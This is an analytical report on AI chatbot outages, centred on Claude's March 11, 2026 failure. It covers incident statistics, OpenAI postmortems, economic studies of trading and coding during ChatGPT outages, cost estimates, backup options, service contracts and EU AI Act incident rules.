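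Status pages cover such faults, but they usually show only which products failed. Chu and colleagues report that 71.79% of Anthropic's incidents affected all three of the services they followed (Claude, the API and the Console), while only 8.20% of OpenAI's affected all four of its services. These figures seem to count an incident once for each service it affected, since the counts behind Anthropic's figure add up to 234 but the company posted only 141 reports.

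The gap between the companies is still wide when each incident is counted once, at 56 out of 104 (54%) for Anthropic and 9 out of 335 (3%) for OpenAI. In 25 of Anthropic's 104 incidents, Claude had problems but the API did not, as on March 11. So that pattern was uncommon but far from unique even in 2023 and 2024, before Claude Code existed.

### Recovery times

Chu and colleagues measured the length of an incident from the first notice to the last. By that measure, the March 11 outage lasted 164 minutes, about three times the median of 56 minutes for Claude. It was still shorter than the mean of 190 minutes, which a few very long incidents pull up. Anthropic resolved 83% of its incidents within three hours, so at least one in six lasted longer than the March 11 outage.

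The study also divides incidents into stages using the labels on the notices. Applied to March 11, this method gives 155 minutes of investigation, three of repair and six of checking. The study's averages for these stages for Claude as a whole were 81, 103 and 123 minutes, though many reports skipped a stage. A dataset built this way would record March 11 as a very slow diagnosis followed by an almost instant repair, although Claude had recovered before the repair stage began.

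The study examines in detail a ChatGPT outage on April 10, 2024, that had almost the same timeline, with 163 minutes of investigation, 10 of repair and seven of checking. User reports fell sharply only when OpenAI began releasing its fix, so the diagnosis probably was slow. Readers can't tell from notices alone whether a diagnosis was really slow or only appeared so.

Microsoft's recovery times look much longer. *An Empirical Study of Automation Gaps in LLM Serving Systems*, a later analysis of the same 156 incidents by Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues, gives a median time from onset to recovery of eight hours in April 2025, seven in May and six in June. A quarter of the May incidents took 49 hours or more.

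But most of those incidents were unlike the March 11 outage. About 96% affected a single endpoint, one of the addresses that receive requests, and almost half ended without engineers changing anything. The sample also contains no incidents from the two most serious levels on Microsoft's scale. A failure of a company's main chat product would probably rank higher than most of the sample and have more engineers working on it.

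Chen and colleagues had to withhold their actual recovery times too, but they compared AI services with Microsoft's other cloud services. AI incidents took 72% longer to resolve on average, partly because monitoring was weaker. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38% of the AI incidents but only 14% of the others. In the 2025 sample, automatic monitors missed 26% of incidents. The lower figure may reflect better monitoring or just a different set of services.

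### How often changes cause failures

In Chen and colleagues' study, engineers ended 15.2% of the severe incidents with a rollback to an earlier version of the code or settings. This is a rough minimum for the share that recent changes caused, since a rollback undoes a change. Configuration, code and operation errors together caused 59%, but some of those faults had probably been present for months before they did any damage.

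The 2025 sample gives a similar lower range. Two of the 156 incidents occurred during rollouts, about eight came from faulty deployment templates, and about 20 came from wrong or missing request headers. If recent changes caused all of these, they would account for 19% of the sample.

Changes are therefore a common cause of serious failures. Neither study separates routine maintenance from new releases, so the share of failures that begin with work like Anthropic's is unknown.

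Chu and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic had more incidents on weekdays, and that incidents were most frequent between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. Pacific time. The March 11 outage, on a Wednesday morning in California, roughly fits this pattern. Either heavy use or engineers' changes could produce it. Character.AI, which people use mainly for leisure, did not have the same weekday pattern, although its engineers presumably work weekdays too. That suggests heavy use is the reason, but 36 reports are too few to settle it.

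### Two routine changes at OpenAI

OpenAI's postmortems show how an ordinary change can stop a chat service. *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* describes the outage that followed on December 11, 2024, when the company was installing a new service to collect measurements from its systems as part of an effort to improve reliability.

OpenAI runs its services on hundreds of clusters of servers, which it manages with a program called Kubernetes. In each cluster, a control plane manages the cluster while other servers handle users' requests. The new service's settings made every server send resource-intensive requests to the control plane, and the resources each request needed grew with the size of the cluster. In the largest clusters, thousands of servers sent these requests at once and overwhelmed the control plane.

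The servers handling users' requests needed the control plane only to look up one another's addresses. They kept copies of recent addresses, so everything seemed to work for up to 20 minutes while the rollout continued. When the copies expired, ChatGPT, the API and the video generator Sora all failed. A test the day before had found no problem because the test cluster was too small.

OpenAI says its engineers identified the cause at 3:16 p.m. Pacific time, the same minute that customers began to have trouble. But they needed the control plane to remove the new service, and it was too overloaded to respond. They shrank the clusters, blocked some of the requests and added capacity until they could reach it. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 p.m. and the last at 7:38 p.m., so the outage lasted 262 minutes. On March 11, too, engineers could have found the cause quickly and needed much longer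 to fix it.

The outage of June 2025 began with a routine daily update to the operating system on OpenAI's GPU servers. According to OpenAI, the update restarted a program that manages network connections at 11:36 p.m. Pacific time on June 9. That program conflicted with OpenAI's own networking software, and the affected servers lost all their network routes, which left their GPUs working but unreachable.

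At 1:45 a.m. only about 5% of requests were failing. Errors were worst from 2 a.m. to 8 a.m., peaking at about 35% for ChatGPT and 25% for the API. Rising demand may explain why errors increased so long after the incident began, since 2 a.m. in California is 10 a.m. in London. Engineers also started reinstalling the affected servers at 2 a.m., which may have temporarily reduced capacity even more. They had no emergency tool for reconnecting servers quickly, and full recovery took until 3 p.m., more than 15 hours after the start. ThousandEyes saw slow and incomplete page loads on ChatGPT, which were consistent with OpenAI's explanation.

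Both changes were hard to undo because the December one overloaded the control plane and the June one cut off the servers. OpenAI recovered much faster when it could simply reverse a change. OpenAI's *Increased errors in the API* describes a faulty routing rule that made most requests to one part of the API fail on June 24, 2025. Engineers removed the rule after 13 minutes. On July 9 they rolled back a bad code change that had caused search errors for about 35 minutes, according to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search*.

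A more recent OpenAI failure looks more like March 11 from a user's point of view. On the evening of June 2, 2026, a configuration rollout made an internal service connect repeatedly to a backend that several products shared. OpenAI reported that this used up capacity and kept some ChatGPT users from logging in or holding conversations for about two and a quarter hours. Unlike on March 11, the API was also affected and responded more slowly. The coding agent Codex rejected requests too, with incorrect messages that users had exceeded their limits.

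### What two sentences leave out

| | Anthropic, March 11, 2026 | OpenAI, December 11, 2024 | OpenAI, June 9–10, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 174 minutes | 262 minutes | 924 minutes |
| Routine change | unspecified database maintenance | new monitoring service | daily operating-system update |
| Start of the change | not given | 2:51 p.m. | 11:36 p.m. |
| Why it caused a failure | not given | overloaded the control plane | removed servers' network routes |
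| Peak error rate | not given | not given | about 35% for ChatGPT, 25% for the API |
| How service returned | not given | reduced the load, then removed the new service | reinstalled servers |
| Prevention | not given | five measures, including emergency access | automatic updates turned off, plus other safeguards |

OpenAI doesn't always disclose this much. Its June 2026 postmortem doesn't identify the shared backend, and most of its incidents up to August 2024 had no postmortem. Detailed accounts also take time. OpenAI published its explanation of the April 2024 outage a week later.

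Still, the extra detail lets customers check whether a company has learned from a failure. In December 2024, OpenAI promised "break-glass" tools for emergency access when the normal route is blocked. In June 2025, it blamed a slow recovery on the lack of such tools. The missing tool was for a different part of the system, so OpenAI had not necessarily broken its promise, but it had evidently fixed the earlier weakness too narrowly. Anthropic's customers could not make a similar check when sign-ins failed again in April 2026, because the company had never said what it would change after March 11.

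## What happens to work when a chatbot stops

Nobody appears to have measured how much work people lost on March 11. Anthropic hasn't said how many users the failure affected, and most of the work they would have done that afternoon would have left no public trace. Researchers have instead studied what people did during ChatGPT outages, mostly in 2023 and 2024. They have focused on share trading and open-source programming because both leave detailed records.

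### Outages as natural experiments

An unexpected outage takes a chatbot away from all its users at once, usually for reasons unrelated to their work, which economists call a natural experiment. It is a better way to find out what the chatbot does for people than comparing users with non-users, who also differ in other ways. Economists compare what people did during the outage with what they did in the same hours on other days, because work (and share trading in particular) varies a lot over the day.

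The method fails if something else caused both the outage and the change in behaviour. Dramatic financial news, for example, might send so many investors to ChatGPT that it crashed. But they would probably also trade more, which would tend to hide a fall in trading rather than create one.

Someone could study March 11 in this way. The outage ran from 10:17 a.m. to 1:11 p.m. New York time, entirely within stock market hours, and the five previous trading days would provide a comparison. The effect would be harder to detect than that of a ChatGPT outage, since ChatGPT had far more users.

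### Share trading during ChatGPT outages

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, studied eight major ChatGPT outages that overlapped US trading hours between February and August 2023. The outages lasted from about 18 minutes to four hours, according to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article published by the researchers' university in Singapore. They came on different days and at different times, so ordinary trading patterns were unlikely to explain the results. The researchers also searched the news to check that no other services had failed at the same times.

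The university's own articles give different figures for the fall in trading volume. Chong puts it at roughly 10% of average volume, and Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, puts it at roughly 6%. Either figure is surprisingly large for a product less than a year old. In earlier research that Chong cites for comparison, share turnover fell by 3% to 7% on the first full day of a power cut affecting 0.5% of US electricity customers. Eight outages is a small sample, even with many stocks, because other market events on the day of an outage can affect all the stocks at once.

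Trading volume began to fall about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information before deciding what to do, not to place trades. The decline was larger for companies that had just released news and for companies whose shares were held more by transient institutional investors, meaning funds that buy and sell frequently.

In their 2024 working paper, Cheng and colleagues also reported that each trade moved the price less than usual and that returns varied less. Bid–ask spreads, the gap between the highest price a buyer offers and the lowest a seller will accept, were narrower. They interpret these changes as a sign that fewer people were trading on information. Dealers lose money to customers who know more than they do, so they can offer narrower spreads when those customers are absent.

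If that is right, prices in the calmer market also reflected less information. Cheng and colleagues found that AI-assisted trading made share prices more informative in the long run. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption*, which also uses ChatGPT outages, reports that prices absorbed information more slowly while the chatbot was down.

### Individual investors

In *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (2026), Xiaoxue He studied retail investors, individuals who trade their own money, during 21 outages in 2023 and 2024 that OpenAI had classified as full outages. They lasted from 16 to 390 minutes and averaged about 101.

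For each stock, He compared every five-minute interval during an outage with the same five minutes on the previous five trading days. On March 20, 2023, for example, ChatGPT failed at 12:41 p.m. and stayed down until after the market closed, which gave 40 intervals. The comparison used only four of the five earlier days because ChatGPT had also failed on the other one.

Trading records don't include the investor's name, but brokers often execute retail orders away from the exchanges, at prices a fraction of a cent better than the public quote. He used that pattern to identify retail trades. The final sample had 1.56 million observations of 2,340 stocks, and he controlled for recent returns, share price, company size, book-to-market ratio, volatility and the number of analysts covering the company.

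Retail volume fell by 5.6% during outages, and the number of retail trades fell by 6.3%, from the usual 65 every five minutes to about 61. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 11% for the fall in trades, which is too wide to tell whether retail investors reacted more or less strongly than the market as a whole.

The estimates barely changed when He left out company news, major economic announcements or outages shorter than 30 minutes. As a further test, He pretended that each outage had happened a day earlier and found no statistically significant fall. But the result for the number of trades only just missed significance at the 10% level, so trading may already have been slightly low before some of the outages.

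As in the earlier study, markets were calmer while ChatGPT was down. Volatility fell by about 9%, one measure of spreads by 4.4% and the price impact of trades by 15%. But He draws almost the opposite conclusion from Cheng and colleagues, arguing that ChatGPT gives many investors similar answers, so they trade in the same direction and overreact. During outages, investors disagreed more and stocks moved together less. Volatility common to all stocks fell by 27.5%, compared with 12.1% for company-specific volatility.

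Both explanations could be correct, since professional funds might use ChatGPT to read company news faster while amateurs use it for tips. The disagreement affects estimates of an outage's cost. If He is right, investors were better off without some of the trades that didn't happen. Lower volume during an outage also doesn't show whether people abandoned their trades or made them later.

He tried to repeat the analysis with outages of competing chatbots but found their public incident histories incomplete or unreliable. LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* describes a study by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic of how share prices react to news, which did include Claude and Gemini. The study's data end in November 2025, and it focused on outages that continued past the market's close. The March 11 outage would not have qualified because it ended almost three hours before the close.

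### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Programmers in Italy lost ChatGPT for much longer. OpenAI blocked access there on March 31, 2023, after the Italian data protection authority objected to its handling of personal data, and restored it four weeks later. The ban was as sudden as an outage, but it affected only one country, so researchers could compare Italians with programmers elsewhere over the same days. Their estimate, known as a difference-in-differences, is

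effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before)

The second bracket removes anything that affected all the countries, such as the approach of Easter. The method assumes that Italian programmers' activity would otherwise have changed in the same way as everyone else's.

Three papers have applied it to GitHub records, with strikingly different results. The first two are versions of the same study.

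*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that users became about 50% less likely to release finished software on a given day. The drop lasted two working days and appeared only among users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. Releases are rare, and the paper's broader measures of activity showed no clear change.

Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), and reached a different conclusion. Less experienced users, defined as those who joined GitHub in 2017 or later, became about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days of the ban. Project owners also accepted a larger share of the changes these users proposed. Experienced users produced about as much as before, though they became somewhat less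 likely to close issues (bug reports and other tasks that a project tracks).

Then Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found that the ban had reduced output, and that beginners had suffered most.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub users | over 8,000 | over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Compared with | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
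| Time studied after the ban began | five working days | four working days | eight weeks, four of them after the ban ended |
| Main measure | any release that day | any output that day | code changes, proposed changes and new projects per week |
| Overall effect | −50% for two days, in one group | no significant change in output | −6.4% |
| Effect on newer users | smaller than on older accounts | about +10% for two days | −15.2% |

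Bonabi and colleagues suggest that a four-day window is too short because developers build software through repeated rounds of coding, testing and feedback. Their own weekly estimates don't support this explanation very well. Output fell by 7.9% in the first week of the ban, which includes all four working days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied. The estimated fall was 2.9% in the second week, 0.7% in the third and 7.4% in the fourth.

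The measures differ too. A beginner who switches from making ten changes on some days and none on others to making one small change every day has more active days but less output. Yet Kreitmeir and Raschky say their results broadly hold when they count actions as well. The two teams also chose different comparison countries and defined beginners differently, with Bonabi and colleagues using only the newest quarter of accounts. None of these differences clearly explains why the effects went in opposite directions. How the ban affected inexperienced programmers is therefore uncertain, but both later papers found little change in the output of experienced ones.

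Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible in Italy during the block, but Bonabi and colleagues say no rival general-purpose chatbot was publicly available, citing launch dates of July 2023 for Bard in the European Union and May 2024 for Claude in Europe. GitHub's Copilot, which completes code as a programmer types, still worked. Output fell by 5.2% in projects that used only languages Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in projects that used none of them. Some people may have switched to Copilot, but the difference is too small to be sure. Some people also got around the block with VPNs, which hide a user's location.

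### Hours, weeks and kinds of work

A three-hour outage could visibly reduce trading without affecting a daily count of code changes, even if hundreds of programmers spent the morning waiting. Programmers can usually write the same code later that day, but traders who miss the first hours after a company's announcement can't go back and trade at the earlier price.

How long people expect to wait also matters. During a short outage, many keep trying or turn to something else. During a ban of unknown length, they have more reason to find a way around it or learn to manage without the chatbot, both of which take time at first. On March 11, some developers began switching tools after about two hours.

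*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) reports that financial analysts' forecasts became less accurate during the Italian ban and that bid–ask spreads widened, whereas spreads narrowed during the short outages. This may be because informed traders are less active for a few hours during a short outage, which makes trading safer, while weeks of poorer analysis leave everyone less certain what a share is worth.

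The coding results are particularly hard to apply to 2026 because they come from older models. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect, and readers overlooked the errors 39% of the time. A beginner could plausibly have worked faster without such a tool. That is much less likely with a current coding agent, which can run its code and correct its mistakes.

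### How much more code now depends on AI

By the time of the March 11 outage, AI was doing far more of the work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers between 2022 and 2026, using Microsoft's internal records to see when each one adopted a new tool. It compared each adopter with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier rather than with current non-users, because many people who appear not to use AI use it privately.

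Tools that complete code as a developer types raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer, such as Claude Code, brought the increase to about 140%. Agents that work alone on an assigned task brought it to 180%. Releases of finished software rose by only 30%.

These figures don't directly measure how much output falls during an outage. An increase of 180% means 2.8 times as many commits, so if losing every tool simply reversed the gains, commits would fall by 64% (1 − 1 ÷ 2.8) and releases by 23% (1 − 1 ÷ 1.3). But the estimates cover tools from several companies, and an outage at Anthropic removes only Anthropic's. They also describe developers who chose to adopt the tools and had time to change how they worked. Someone who has let an agent write most of a program may now be slower to change it by hand than before adopting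 the agent, because the code is unfamiliar, so the loss during an outage could be larger than the original gain.

The gap between commits and releases points the other way, at least for short outages. Demirer and colleagues explain it by bottlenecks, since people still have to review the code and decide when to release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version, with one stage of production and equal weights for the two inputs, is

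output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the code reaching reviewers and H is their effort. Both start at 1, and so does output. If A doubles while H stays the same, output rises by only 21%, and no amount of extra code can raise it by more than 26%. If A instead halves, output falls by 39%.

That fall would take time to appear. Agents often produce code faster than people can check it, so many teams probably have finished code waiting for review. If Claude Code stopped for three hours, reviewers could work through the queue, and the next release might come out on schedule. A team without a queue would notice much sooner.

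Writing more code doesn't necessarily produce more value, either. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had risen across major app marketplaces since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. Some of the code developers didn't write on March 11 may have been for programs that hardly anyone would have used.

Far fewer people outside software depended on agents. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March and found that 81% had tried chatbots for research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents. Many of those who hadn't adopted agents could probably have gone back to their older methods for an afternoon.

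### The cost of a three-hour outage

The cost depends mainly on whether tasks can wait. Suppose 50 people at an invented company lose Claude.ai for three hours, and half of their work in that time depends on it. The outage then disrupts 75 hours of work. A rough formula for the cost is

cost = w(rD + I) + vL

D is the number of hours of work people postpone, and r is the extra time needed to pick it up again, as a share of D. I is the number of hours people spend idle because they have nothing else useful to do. L is the number of hours of work nobody will do because the moment has passed, such as preparing for a meeting that took place at noon. An hour of staff time costs w, and an hour of lost work would have been worth v.

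Take w as $80, r as 10% and v as $200.

| What happens | D | I | L | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the work waits, and people do other things | 75 | 0 | 0 | $600 |
| Most of it waits, some people are idle and some work is lost | 60 | 15 | 15 | $4,680 |
| All of it waits, and people are idle throughout | 75 | 75 | 0 | $6,600 |

The simplest estimate, 50 people for three hours at $80 an hour, would be $12,000, or 20 times the lowest figure in the table. In the middle case, lost work is a fifth of the disrupted hours but 64% of the cost. One missed bid for a $20,000 contract that the company would otherwise have won could easily matter more than all the other losses.

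Almost everything can wait for the first half hour of an outage. After that, deadlines begin to pass and people run out of other things to do, so each extra minute may do more harm than the last, until they find another way to work. Agents together can also lose more working time than their user does. A developer who normally runs four Claude Code sessions at once could lose 12 hours of the agents' work in a three-hour outage, though perhaps not 12 hours' worth of useful results.

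On March 11, however, Claude Code users lost access gradually. If their tokens lasted eight hours and expired at evenly spread times, as assumed earlier, the average user would have been locked out for about 32 of the 174 minutes. Fifty developers would then have lost about 26 hours of access in total, compared with up to 145 hours for 50 people who relied on the chat service.

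## Backup models, service contracts and incident registers

A customer who had created an API key before March 11 could have kept using Claude throughout the outage. Anyone without a key probably couldn't have created one during it, because new sign-ins to Anthropic's Console were failing too.

The table shows whether a key and four other backups would have worked on March 11, during the network fault in Anthropic's model-serving system on March 27, and on September 3, when several chatbots failed at once.

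| Backup | March 11 | March 27 | September 3 | Main cost of keeping it ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key | yes | no | mostly no | very little until used |
| Claude through Amazon or Google | almost certainly | probably | unknown | an engineer's time |
| Another company's model | yes | probably | depends on the company | subscriptions and testing |
| Model on the customer's own computer | yes | yes | yes | hardware, weaker answers |
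| Working without AI | yes | yes | yes | slower work |

### Other routes to Claude

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, API customers pay for what they use, so an unused API key costs almost nothing. But Anthropic can require customers to buy credits in advance, and those credits can expire.

An API key is more useful to programmers than to people who use the chat app. A developer can give it to Claude Code and continue from the session history saved on the same machine. Someone who works in Claude.ai would need a separate chat program and would still have no access to old chats or uploaded files.

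The API also fails fairly often. It seems to have worked normally throughout only three of the nine March and April failures compared earlier, those on March 3, March 11 and April 13. For the Sonnet 4.6 errors Anthropic reported on March 12, the simplest backup was a different Claude model, which a programmer can usually select by changing one line of code.

Amazon and Google also sell access to Claude through their own platforms, Bedrock and Vertex AI. Each company hosts and manages its platform, according to Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*. Neither platform should have needed Anthropic's application database on March 11, and both could probably have avoided the March 27 fault. Using them would not help if the fault was in the model itself or if the cloud provider failed, as Amazon did in October 2025.

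Customers who use a cloud platform as a backup pay Anthropic's standard rates unless they agree otherwise. They need to set up the account and permissions and adapt their software beforehand. Anthropic disclaims responsibility for the cloud platforms, so these customers have a second company to deal with when something breaks.

### Another company's model, or none

A rival's model can be used when a failure is confined to Anthropic, but it takes more preparation. In *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, Ticong (2026) suggests temporarily removing the main model and checking that employees can finish the same task with the backup, without requesting access, rewriting their prompts or waiting for an engineer. Many teams would have failed that test on March 11 because their prompts and background material were in Claude.ai chats they couldn't open.

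For the earlier example of a company with 50 employees, a second subscription at an assumed $20 a month per employee would cost $12,000 a year. In the middle case, a three-hour outage cost the company $4,680, so the backup would have to prevent the full cost of about three such outages a year to pay for itself. Claude had four failures of roughly that length or longer in March and April alone, though they did not all fall within one company's working day. A few shared API accounts that charge by use would be much cheaper.

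Notebookcheck recommends a model that runs on the user's own hardware, such as Meta's free Muse Glimmer, which needs 24 GB of graphics memory. It works without an internet connection, but its answers are not as good as those of the large cloud models. It may be good enough for editing a letter but not for a difficult programming task.

During an undated outage of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, the University of Iowa advised people to try again in a few moments and to use other tools for critical tasks. Deciding in advance how long to keep retrying helps, because retrying is sensible for a five-minute fault but could have wasted most of a morning on March 11.

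### The overlapping outages of September 3

On September 3, 2026, switching to another chatbot was less reliable than usual. The times below come from Ticong's and Notebookcheck's accounts, and the report counts are the peaks on Downdetector.

| Service | Failure (UTC) | Peak reports | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:26–16:16 | about 1,400 | infrastructure issues |
| Grok | about 13:30–17:07 | about 1,200 | outage at its Memphis computing centre |
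| ChatGPT | 14:43–16:55 | over 35,000 (US) | "a routing error" |
| Gemini | no official outage | about 500 | none |

Ticong calculated that Claude, Grok and ChatGPT were all affected at the same time for 93 minutes, which matches the time from the start of ChatGPT's problems to Claude's recovery. Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI logged its incident at 14:58, which would shorten the overlap to 78 minutes.

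A Claude customer with a ChatGPT account had a working backup for the first 77 minutes of Claude's 170-minute failure. After that, ChatGPT was unavailable for some users too. Gemini would have been a better choice. Its users also reported slow and failed responses, but these reports were relatively few, and some may have come from people who blamed the wrong service.

An API key would not have been a sufficient backup, because Anthropic listed the API among the affected products. According to Notebookcheck, Anthropic's list of affected models included versions of Mythos, Fable and Opus but no version of Sonnet or Haiku, so switching to one of those smaller models might have worked. Sonnet 5 had failed for 19 minutes earlier that day, but it recovered half an hour before the larger outage began.

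Nobody has publicly established a common cause. While the failures were ongoing, Politis' *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Hit by Widespread Disruptions* reported speculation about Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds and about internet routing. It also cited trouble at Cursor, a programming tool, as a sign of a wider problem, but this is weak evidence because Cursor depends on OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs and would have had trouble anyway. Other reports attributed the failures to a Microsoft data centre region in the eastern United States, but Notebookcheck found no entry for that region in Microsoft's incident history.

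A link between the Claude and Grok outages is more plausible. The two failed within minutes of each other, and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, apologised to its "impacted compute partners" for the Memphis outage. Anthropic rents the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. Neither company has confirmed a link. ChatGPT failed more than an hour later, and OpenAI's explanation suggests a separate fault.

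Coincidence is also less far-fetched than it sounds. By the companies' figures of September 4, Claude.ai had been down for 0.6% of the previous 90 days and ChatGPT for 0.36%. If their failures were independent and equally likely at any hour, the expected overlap in 90 days would be

0.6% × 0.36% × 129,600 minutes ≈ 2.8 minutes

If all Claude.ai and ChatGPT failures fell within the same 40 working hours each week, the expected overlap would be about 12 minutes a quarter. Failures come in long blocks, so that average could mean one 93-minute overlap about every two years. These figures are rough because both companies may count partial outages as less than full downtime. Even so, ChatGPT would have been a useful backup that quarter, since the known overlap was about an hour and a half, compared with the equivalent of 13 hours of Claude.ai downtime.

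### What Anthropic owed its customers

Anthropic's standard contracts did not entitle customers to a credit for the March 11 outage. The company supplies the API and its Team and Enterprise plans "as is" and "as available", under commercial terms that include no uptime figure or downtime credit. The terms also exclude claims for lost profits and the cost of substitute services, so a company that paid to use OpenAI that afternoon could not recover the money from Anthropic. Any other liability is generally capped at the customer's fees for the previous 12 months. ConductAtlas, a site that archives such documents, found that the version dated June 17, 2025 was still current in October 2026, so it presumably applied on March 11.

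Anthropic gives an availability figure only for Priority Tier, a plan for API customers who committed to a fixed amount of capacity. According to Anthropic's *Service tiers*, the plan "targets 99.5 percent uptime", which would allow 10.8 hours of downtime in 90 days. This is a target rather than a guarantee, and Anthropic mentions no credit for missing it. The company no longer sells the plan, which excludes its newest models. Ordinary API requests get "best-effort availability".

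Large customers can try to negotiate better terms. Redress Compliance's *The SLA Gap in Enterprise AI Contracts* describes a financial firm that lost access to an AI platform's API for four hours. The consultancy, which sells help with such negotiations, says it then negotiated a 99.9% uptime commitment for the firm, with credits worth 30 days of fees for any breach.

A 99.9% monthly uptime commitment would allow about 45 minutes of downtime in March. The March 11 outage would have breached it if the contract covered Claude.ai and counted slow service as downtime. Customers whose contracts covered only the API would have received no compensation. Customers whose staff mainly use the chat service therefore need a commitment that includes chat and sign-in.

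Individual subscribers in the United States had even less to rely on. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in force since the previous October, disclaim any warranty of availability and make payments non-refundable unless the terms or the law provide otherwise. They also cap Anthropic's total liability at six months of the subscriber's fees or $100, whichever is greater.

European subscribers had a better argument. In its terms for the European Economic Area, Anthropic accepts a legal duty to provide a service that conforms to the contract. Its British terms preserve similar rights for paying subscribers. EU consumer rules treat short interruptions as a lack of conformity if they are more than negligible or if they recur. A three-hour outage on a working day probably meets that test, particularly as sign-ins had failed nine days earlier.

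But the usual remedy is to repair the service, which Anthropic did the same day. If a court also ordered a price reduction and considered only the time lost, a subscriber paying €20 a month would get back about 8 cents, because the outage lasted 0.39% of the month. The European and British terms also prohibit business use and exclude liability for business interruption, which would make it hard for a freelancer to claim for a missed deadline.

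Anthropic has sometimes compensated users voluntarily. In November 2025 it reset everyone's usage limits after wrongly counting some Sonnet usage as Opus usage, according to its *Model usage attribution issues* (2025). Fortune reported that Anthropic did the same for all subscribers in April 2026, after acknowledging that three engineering mistakes had made Claude Code perform worse. A reset mainly benefits people who were close to their limits. Anthropic mentioned no reset, credit or refund in its notices about the March 11 outage.

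### Whether an outage is an AI incident

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a public monitor of AI incidents based on news reports. Software writes a summary of each event and a reason for its classification, and the OECD warns that the entries don't represent its official views. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system led to harm, such as injury, a violation of rights, disruption of critical infrastructure, or damage to property or communities.

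The software has applied that definition inconsistently to outages. OECD's *Global ChatGPT Outage Disrupts Service Worldwide* (2026) states that a failure on July 19, with just over 250 complaints, "fits the definition" because it disrupted critical infrastructure and harmed communities. ChatGPT failed again six days later. OECD's *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* states that ChatGPT is not critical infrastructure and that nobody reported any harm within the definition. The text then contradicts itself and repeats one sentence dozens of times, and the entry still lists economic or property harm.

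In the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Experiences Brief Service Outage*, the software labeled Claude's July 27 outage a "limited incident" because users had lost the service, even though Claude was not critical infrastructure. The OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* similarly counted the September 3 disruption itself as the harm.

It makes more sense to classify an outage by what it led to. By that standard March 11 was probably not an AI incident, since the only known consequences were delayed work, inconvenience and one user's report of a missing conversation. The reasoning above would easily include March 11, which drew about 40 times as many user reports as the July 19 outage. But it would also include nearly every other outage, so the requirement of harm would add nothing to the requirement of a malfunction. Anyone using the monitor to measure trends in AI harm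 should count outages separately.

The EU's AI Act sets a higher bar for a "serious incident". An incident or malfunction must directly or indirectly lead to at least one of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

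An outage can meet the first part of this definition. The European Commission's draft guidance gives "AI system downtime" as an example of an incident or malfunction, according to the law firm Hunton. It is debatable whether a failed database counts as a malfunction of an AI system when the models are working, though users could reasonably regard Claude.ai as a single system.

The March 11 outage does not appear to meet the second part. Nobody has reported a death, a serious injury or a breach of fundamental rights. The service came back after 174 minutes, so the disruption was not irreversible, and lost working time is not obviously harm to property. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2025), points out that the Act leaves many terms vague or undefined, but only a very broad reading would include this outage.

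In any case, the Act's main reporting rule, Article 73, would not have required Anthropic to report the outage. It applies only to providers of "high-risk" systems, which lawmakers consider a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, as Latham & Watkins explain. The rule was not due to take effect until August 2026. The EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

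A separate rule, Article 55, requires companies to report serious incidents involving general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Freshfields notes that the draft guidance doesn't cover this duty. Article 55 probably applies to Anthropic's most capable models, but those kept working on March 11.

The answer could be different for an outage with worse consequences, even if the database fault and its duration were the same as on March 11. For example, if a hospital relied on Claude.ai to check urgent prescriptions and a patient died because staff had no other way to check them, the outage could have indirectly led to the death.
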